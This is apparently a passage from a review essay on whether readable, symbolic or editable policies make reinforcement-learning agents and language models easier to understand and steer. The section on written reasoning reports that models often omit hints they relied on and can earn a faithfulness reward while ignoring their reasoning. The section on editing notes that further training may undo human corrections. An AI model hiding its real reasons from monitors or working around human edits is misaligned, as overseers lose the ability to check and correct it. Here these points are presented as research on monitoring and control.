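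Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts and that reward alone is not enough to produce agents that understand their tasks, contrary to Silver and colleagues' hypothesis. Their results clearly show that a high score on the training game is poor evidence that an agent has mastered the game, but they are weaker evidence that the agents rely on shortcuts. A network trained only with moving cars may fail when the cars stop because the situation is new, even if it never relied on a misleading cue.

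The comparison with people has similar problems. The participants had a lifetime of experience with roads and ladders, and they always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice. Some variations may also remove ways to earn points. For instance, an agent that had learned to score by punching monkeys in Kangaroo might score much less when the monkeys are gone. It would be failing to pursue the intended goal, but in a different way from the agent in Pong. To tell such cases apart, researchers need either a policy they can read or a separate test for each suspected cue.

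### Experiments with human readers

The people who found the Pong shortcut had built the system themselves. Other readers may find a tree less helpful, and only a few experiments have tested this.

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people received three policies for cart-pole: a decision tree, a list of rules, and a neural network whose weights the researchers had simplified to make the arithmetic easier. For each policy, they worked out what the agent would do in five states. They finished faster with the tree and the rules, and rated both as easier to interpret and use. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. The paper reports times and ratings but not how many answers were right, so it shows that trees are less frustrating, but not necessarily that people understand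 them better.

The trees in this experiment used gradual tests during training so that an algorithm could adjust them smoothly, and the researchers then converted these into yes-or-no tests. The conversion lowered the tree's average return only from 500 to 499.5 on cart-pole, but from 97.9 to −88 on a lunar landing task. The version that people can read may therefore be a much worse policy than the one that learned from reward.

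*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) reports a larger experiment, in which 231 people watched short videos of a simulated car on a motorway and predicted its next actions from five options. They answered four questions without help and then again with an explanation of the car's policy. Each person saw the policy as a tree, a program or one of two English descriptions. In the second round, people with the tree got an estimated 1.3 more questions right than people with the clearer English description, and 1.1 more than people with the basic one. Yet participants rated the clearer description as more useful than the tree.

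People with little computing experience, however, improved more with the clearer description than with the tree. This is hard to reconcile with the overall advantage of trees, because only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience. The estimates come from statistical models that adjust for experience and other factors, so they may not describe a typical participant. Some people found the program actively unhelpful, and one said it made them doubt their first answer.

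People can predict an agent more easily when they have no other task. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied people building a house in Minecraft with a robot that fetched and crafted materials. The robot used one small decision tree to infer what the person was doing and another to choose its own action. In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play that paused every two minutes for questions. Seeing either a tree or a short phrase about the robot's current decision helped them understand the robot better than seeing no explanation, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of its next action.

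In the second experiment, 30 people built the house themselves. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how quickly they had built it alone. Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the tree didn't speed them up. Experts were slower with explanations, and slower with both trees on the screen than with one. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already had a good idea of what the robot would do, so reading about it took more time than it saved. Participants also rated the robot as more intelligent when it displayed a tree than when it explained nothing, although its program was the same. A readable policy can therefore improve people's opinion of an agent without helping them work with it.

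A later experiment used the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players prepare soups together. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, assigned 50 people to five groups of ten. One group could study their partner's decision tree between rounds, and another played with the same partner without seeing the tree. Seeing the tree did not measurably improve the score, although with ten people per group the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement. In the more complex of two kitchens, people who could also edit the tree scored higher than people who could only look at it. A partner controlled by a neural network did better than the partners whose trees people could only read, but it had also learned a stronger policy before it played with any participants.

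*ReShap* reports the most recent of these experiments, in which 50 people used the tree with unnamed features to work out an agent's action in four states of Ms. Pac-Man, and rated how much they trusted the tree. Even perfect answers would show only that people can compare numbers and follow branches, which is not a good reason to trust a policy.

In these experiments, people did much less with trees than supervision would require. The trees in the Minecraft experiments had four leaves each, and those in the Overcooked experiment had two or three before anyone edited them. None of the experiments tested whether people could find a fault like the one in Pong. We therefore don't know how often a reader who doesn't already suspect a shortcut would notice one, especially in a tree with hundreds of leaves.

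### Written reasoning in language models

Reward-trained language models write out reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning is much easier to read than a decision tree, and developers hope to use it to monitor the models, but for that it has to be *faithful*. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision, from merely plausible reasoning. A rule in a purely symbolic policy is faithful because the agent uses it to compute its action, even if a reader misunderstands a predicate. Written reasoning is not guaranteed to be faithful, so researchers have to test it.

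One test gives the model a question with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a complete account of its reasoning should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20 percent of the time. It also cites evidence that models trained to reason are more faithful than other models, though far from perfect. The test detects omissions, and an explanation that omits one influence may still be accurate about the others. But the omission matters a great deal if a supervisor is looking for that influence.

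In another test, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. According to *Of Chains and Gains*, earlier studies found that the answer often stays the same when the reasoning is incomplete, which suggests that the model did not need the rest. Models also follow an inserted mistake less often after training for reasoning. This result is ambiguous, because a model that ignores a mistake may rely too little on its own reasoning or may have corrected the error.

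*Position* (2026) describes a third approach, which tests the reasons that the model gives. Suppose a model recommends a longer route and writes that the bridge is closed. Researchers can change the question so that the bridge is open. If the model still recommends the longer route, the closed bridge was probably not the reason for its recommendation. Delfosse and colleagues did something similar when they hid the opponent in Pong, but in this approach the model's own explanation determines what to change.

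Measured faithfulness depends on the circumstances, so a single percentage for "the faithfulness of language models" would mean little. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with how and where a model learns what the user would prefer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) finds that training models to reason more briefly does not always make their reasoning less informative.

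Models that act over many steps have another shortcut, because their prompts contain long records of instructions, observations and past actions that may be enough to predict the next action. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) argues that an agent can therefore improve with training without relying more on its written reasoning. As in Pong, we can't tell from a better score which information the agent is using.

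Developers could reward faithfulness directly, but they would need a way to measure it. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested this approach on a model that reasons before it decides whether to act. The researchers rewarded the model when its decisions depended on its reasoning, which they measured by altering the reasoning text. Faithfulness did not measurably improve, and results differed more between repeated training runs than between the different rewards. One explanation they give is that the model's decisions depended more on whether any reasoning was present than on what it contained, so the model could earn the reward while ignoring the content.

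## Controllability: whether explicit knowledge makes an agent easier to direct

*Controllability* is the degree to which someone can set, restrict or correct an agent's behaviour as intended without causing other changes. A test of controllability therefore needs to measure how often the intended changes occur and how often unintended ones do.

An agent can be easy to read and still hard to control. The racing program that NDPS found is short, but nothing in it refers to bends. Someone who wanted the car to slow down before one particular bend could change the weight of 48.79, but that would affect the car's acceleration on the whole track.

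An agent can also be easy to direct when nobody can read its weights. Designers could train a network with an extra input that is 1 for "drive cautiously" and 0 for "drive fast". If the network always responds correctly, anyone can direct it by setting that input. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) cites policies that take a preference as input in this way, but points out that a finished policy may have no such input. Such an input also limits users to the choices its designers planned. Rules seem more flexible, because a person can rewrite them to meet a need that nobody foresaw.

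### The argument for symbols

The claim that symbolic parts make an agent more controllable depends on five premises:

1. The explicit part determines the behaviour.
2. Its symbols mean what people take them to mean.
3. People can foresee what an edit will do.
4. The edit survives further training on reward.
5. The cost in performance is acceptable.

Editing an agent's explicit knowledge may have no effect if that knowledge doesn't determine its behaviour, or the wrong effect if people misunderstand the symbols or can't foresee the consequences. Whether an edit survives further training matters only for agents that keep learning. Any loss of performance also matters, because people are unlikely to deploy a controllable agent that can't do its job.

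### Neural DNF-MT: editing rules and putting them back

The most complete attempt to build an agent of this kind comes from Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*. They designed a network that a program can convert into logical rules and, after a person has edited the rules, back into a network. Each input lies between −1 (false) and 1 (true), and each unit computes

$$y=\tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i+\beta\Big),\qquad \beta=\delta\Big(\max_i|w_i|-\sum_i|w_i|\Big)$$

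where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With δ at 1, the unit works like "and". Suppose it has two inputs, each with a weight of 6, so that β is 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the total is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6 and the output is almost exactly 1. If one is false, the total is −6 and the output is almost −1. With δ at −1, β is 6 and the unit works like "or", since one true input is enough. A negative weight means "not".

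The policy has a layer of "and" units followed by an "or" unit for each action, and it trains with PPO. The size of δ grows from 0.1 to 1 during training, because the network may not learn any rules if the logic is strict from the start. Extra terms in the training objective push the outputs towards 1 or −1. A program then extracts the rules:

1. It removes connections that make no difference to the agent's behaviour.
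2. It replaces small weights with 0 and all the others with 6 or −6.
3. It removes unnecessary connections again.
4. It writes each remaining unit as a rule.

For tasks that require random choices, the program does not change the weights of the "or" units, and the rules include probabilities. In a corridor where the agent sees only whether there are walls beside it, one rule was to go left with probability 0.581 and right with probability 0.419 when there were no walls beside it. For policies without random choices, Baugh and colleagues prove that the final network and its rules always agree, so each can be translated into the other.

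| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Corridors of up to 11 cells, some of which reverse left and right | About as good as an ordinary network |
| Blackjack | Won 42.2% of hands before extraction and 40.8% after it; an ordinary network won 42.8% |
| Taxi (collect and deliver a passenger) | Training on reward failed, so the researchers distilled an ordinary network; after extraction, the policies got stuck from an average of 3.3 of 300 starting states |
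| Door Corridor (turn, then open three doors) | 26 of 32 training runs succeeded, and 25 of those gave working rules |

Baugh and colleagues blame the losses on the step that rounds the weights. In one failed run, an "or" unit had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33, and rounding turned them all into 6. A condition that had hardly mattered now counted as much as the others, so in one situation the unit's output jumped from −0.86 to 1 and the rules produced two actions at once.

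The researchers edited the rules in Door Corridor, where the agent sees the 3 × 3 cells in front of it. An extra layer learned its own predicates from this view, and one run produced three rules:

`turn_right ← a5, a8`

`forward ← a2`

`toggle ← a3`

Toggling opens a door, and `a3` is true when there is a closed door directly ahead. The researchers then changed the task so that the agent had to stop in front of the goal and toggle it, instead of walking onto it. They added a condition to the second rule and wrote a fourth:

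`forward ← not a1, a2`

`toggle ← a1, not a3, a12`

Another edit handled a version where the agent had to stand on the goal and toggle. After both edited policies were converted back into networks, they finished in the fewest possible steps without further training. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed both new versions.

That failure is weak evidence that symbols make an agent easier to direct, because the researchers wrote the new requirement into the rules but gave the ordinary network no information about it. The corridor also has a fixed layout, so an edit could break little else. The edit relied on `a1` and `a12`, which the original rules didn't use. If no learned predicate had distinguished the goal from the rest of the corridor, nobody could have written the new rules.

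### Whether the explicit part determines the behaviour

In many neurosymbolic agents, a network can act without the rules or decide details the rules don't specify. BlendRL's network can choose an action that no rule mentions, and in NEXUS the rules choose a skill but an unreadable network carries it out. Editing the rules doesn't change these networks.

Some designers try to close this gap by making every decision pass through named concepts, such as "the door is open". The network first predicts the concepts and then chooses an action from them, so a person can overwrite a concept to see the effect. *LICORICE* (2024) reports that changing only whether the door is open changed an agent's action. Randomizing a fifth of the concept labels sharply reduced reward, and correcting more of the labels raised it again.

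The effect of such corrections varies. *Prism* (2026) assigned each position in the board game Go to a concept, then replaced the concept with each of five alternatives in 500 positions. The chosen move changed in 69.4 percent of the 2,500 trials. This shows that the concepts affect the choice of move, but because the test counted any change, it doesn't show that a person could use them to get a particular move. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a method for choosing which concepts an agent should use. With simulated human corrections, agents with these concepts earned 87 percent more reward than the best alternative in a grid world, but only 0.5 percent more in the Atari game Boxing.

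A network may also learn to bypass its concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), which studies image classifiers, argues that such a model should respond less when someone corrects its concepts. The surest remedy is to leave the network out of the decision. In *Kintsugi* (2026), a program carries out household tasks by following a set of rules, so any edit to the rules takes effect directly. After one round of edits, the agent recognised a lamp as the tool it needed, walked to it and used it at the right moment. Although the rules fully determine the agent's behaviour, an edit can still have consequences its author didn't expect.

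### Whether people understand what they are editing

A person who edits a rule relies on the names of its predicates, but GRAIL's experiments showed that a predicate's meaning can drift during training. Neural DNF-MT's predicates start without names, so Baugh and colleagues worked out possible definitions afterwards. They defined `a2`, the condition for moving forward, as true when there is a wall in the top right corner of the agent's view. In this corridor, that wall is presumably a reliable sign that the agent is facing the right way. In a room with different walls, it would be a bad reason to move forward, but someone who had renamed the predicate `path_clear` might not notice the problem until the agent hit an obstacle.

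When the symbols have fixed meanings, short edits can work very well. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* distils networks into small Python programs that compare the positions of objects. The Pong program used the opponent's height in one of its six tests. After the researchers replaced that height with the ball's, the program played as well as before in the normal game and no longer did worse when the opponent stopped moving after each shot. Delfosse and colleagues, by contrast, had to retrain their agent after removing the opponent from its inputs. The edit probably needed no retraining because the two heights are almost always nearly equal, so the other numbers in the program didn't have to change.

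The same researchers edited a program for Seaquest, which had learned to shoot enemies and leave its divers underwater. They added one line at the top:

`if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"`

The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent, but this figure doesn't measure side effects. Because the line comes first, it overrides every other rule whenever its condition holds, including any that would shoot or dodge an enemy. The Pong experiment is more informative about control because it tested the edited program in both the new and old situations.

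The people who made these edits were experts on their own systems. In the Overcooked experiment by Paleja and colleagues, participants could change the tests, actions and probabilities in their partner's decision tree, up to a limit of 16 leaves. In the more complex kitchen, their scores rose significantly over four rounds, and people who already knew about decision trees improved more. In the simpler kitchen, scores first fell after people started editing, and they did not improve significantly over the four rounds. Participants rated the editing tool's usability at 58 on average, but ratings varied widely.

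Software can help people edit explicit knowledge. *Editable XAI* (2026) had people write and revise decision trees for a prediction task, with or without suggestions from an AI system. People without suggestions took more rounds to finish and kept adjusting thresholds. One participant's first tree was right 66 percent of the time, and four AI edits raised this to about 72 percent. Such help improves accuracy on known examples, but an edit made for another reason, such as safety, may have to lower that accuracy.

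### Whether an edit survives further training

Suppose the agent in the key-and-door game has the key and can reach the door in three moves, or in five by a detour. Someone edits its rules to make it take the detour because the short route has wet paint on it. The short route has a return of 8.1 and the detour 6.56. The reward doesn't depend on the paint, so if training continues and can change the edited rule, it will tend to undo the edit.

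Many systems let training change a person's rules on purpose. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, inserted advice into a Q-learner, which then refined it through experience. Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, turned handwritten decision trees into networks. For cart-pole, a person might write that the cart should move left if it is to the right of the centre. The network represents this test as

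$$D=\sigma\big(\alpha(w\cdot x-c)\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped function with values from 0 to 1, $w$ picks out the cart's position and $c$ is the centre, 0. With α at 1 and the cart at position 2, the test is true to degree 0.88. Training can then change $w$, $c$, α and the action, and the system adds new branches where they would make the agent more decisive.

Trees written by untrained people raised the expected reward by more than 80 percent before training and more than 60 percent after it, compared with other methods. Silva and Gombolay also corrupted some trees by randomly reversing weights, thresholds and actions, and report that the method still performed well on cart-pole and lunar landing. This is reassuring for someone whose advice may be wrong, but the same training could also undo a deliberate restriction, because the reward alone doesn't distinguish a restriction that lowers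 the reward from a mistake.

Baugh and colleagues leave training from an edited policy to future work, so their experiments don't show whether the edits would last. Research on language models suggests that edits can be fragile. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that further training erased edited facts much more easily than facts the model had learned originally. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) adds that losing an edit doesn't always restore the old answer. In one case, an edit changed an answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after further training the model answered "London". These edits changed weights rather than rules, so they are only an analogy for edits to a rule-based policy.

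A designer can protect an edit by freezing the rule, enforcing it with a shield, or adding a penalty to the reward. Freezing is the simplest, but in a mixed agent the network may learn to compensate for a rule that lowers its reward.

### What an editable policy costs

With their training partners, the trees in the Overcooked experiment averaged 315 points in the simpler kitchen and 171 in the complex one, while the networks averaged 403 and 295. With human partners, the network did significantly better than every kind of tree in the simpler kitchen, including those people could edit. In the complex kitchen, its lead over the editable trees was not significant. Editing may therefore have made up for part of the trees' initial disadvantage, although the groups were small.

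How much performance an agent loses by using explicit knowledge depends on the task. The Python programs matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games with 64 nodes, but they failed to control two simulated walking robots. *Prism* found no measurable loss from making its Go agents use concepts. Neural DNF-MT lost little performance at blackjack but was harder to train than an ordinary network.

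### Control by changing activations

A person can also direct a network without turning it into rules. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a 3.5-million-weight agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was later placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner anyway.

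About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers found 11 channels in which high values marked the position of the cheese. They then set one of the 32,768 activations, in one of these 11 channels, to 5.5, which often drew the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

Control was measured as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps on the direct route to each square. Changing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and changing all 11 gave 0.695. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1.3 percent of the time, although it could often recover from a mistake. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either method, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it.

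The researchers also found vectors that worked only when added or only when subtracted. Subtracting a "cheese vector" made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a "top right vector" drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. A rule with a named condition is easier to reverse because one can put "not" in front of the condition.

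Both this work and the Sokoban experiments by Bush and colleagues depended on finding activations with a meaning that a person could state. Poupart and colleagues show that activation editing doesn't always need this. The usual method collects examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour and adds the average difference between their activations. They tested it on an agent that could reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. At the fork, the agent sees the same thing whichever way it is about to go, so a network without memory has the same activations $h$ in both cases:

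$$h^+-h^-=h-h=0$$

The examples differ only after the turn, when it is too late to affect the choice. Poupart and colleagues instead calculate which change in the activations would make the wanted action more likely:

$$v=\text{average of } (G-b)\,\nabla_h \ln\pi(a\mid o)$$

Here $G$ is a temporary reward for the wanted behaviour, $b$ is a baseline and $o$ is what the agent observes. This is the policy-gradient formula applied to activations instead of weights. The table shows how often agents took the route the researchers wanted.

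| Method | Upper route | Lower route |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 43% | 57% |
| Average difference in activations | 41% | 52% |
| Policy-gradient vector | 82% | 83% |
| Retraining the weights | 86% | 92% |

Anyone can remove the vector later, and vectors for different goals can sometimes be combined. In chess, three vectors for different tactics all helped a network find the right moves when researchers applied them together.

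The effects of vectors were less predictable in simulated football. A vector that rewarded passing raised one team's completed passes from 6 to about 30 per match. The team's average goal difference fell from 0.2 to −0.4, but results varied too much between matches to show that the vector was responsible. When the researchers fitted a passing vector to a team that already passed often, completed passes fell from about 70 to 28 instead of rising, and a user could not have foreseen this by inspecting the vector.

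*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports that the steering vectors that worked in language models were 26 and 77 times as large as the natural changes they were meant to imitate. A vector can therefore produce the desired output without recreating the state in which the model would normally produce it. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) notes that activation steering can also make a model less fluent or worse at reasoning.

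### Control by written instructions

People usually direct language models with written instructions. The instructions are symbolic, but a network determines how they are applied, so the policy itself doesn't have to be symbolic. *Jev-Guard* (2026) edited the written rules for a model that checks the actions of AI agents, without changing the model's weights. The edit was meant to change the verdict in 30 cases and leave it unchanged in 30 control cases, which measured side effects.

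The model produces both a choice between "compliant" and "violation" and a separate safety rating. The choice was right before and after the edit in only 21 of the 30 target cases, but it was right in all 30 controls. The safety rating was right in all 30 target cases but only 24 controls. For example, when an edit cut the time limit for keeping data from 90 days to 30, the choice stayed at "compliant" in all six cases that now broke the rule. The safety rating was correct in those six cases but wrongly rejected six others in which the data would be kept for 14 days, which the rule allowed. A program that compared the number of days with the limit would have made neither mistake, although it could handle only rules that someone had expressed in code.

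The wording of an instruction can matter as much as its content. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) describes a robot that let go of objects too early. In replays of 16 of these failures with the instruction "Put the cube in the bowl", the robot kept its grip every time. Editing the weights was harder. Seven AI agents each tried this to correct the robot's failures on a different task, and only one produced an edit that passed the final test. In a later attempt at a stacking task, an edit removed the wrong decision, but the robot still lacked the skill to place the object properly, which a new rule would not have supplied either.

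### The missing comparison

No experiment seems to have compared editing rules, changing activations and giving instructions as ways to make the same change to equally capable agents. The Overcooked experiment comes closest, but its participants could not direct the neural partner. Poupart and colleagues compared activation changes with retraining, and Baugh and colleagues compared edited rules with a network that nobody had tried to correct.

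Pong would be a good place to start, because researchers already know which correction they want. Using three agents that play about equally well, one group could edit a decision tree, another could change a network's activations, and a third could instruct a language model. The researchers would have to test each agent in both the normal game and the version with a motionless opponent, record how long each correction took to find, and repeat the tests after more training on the original reward.
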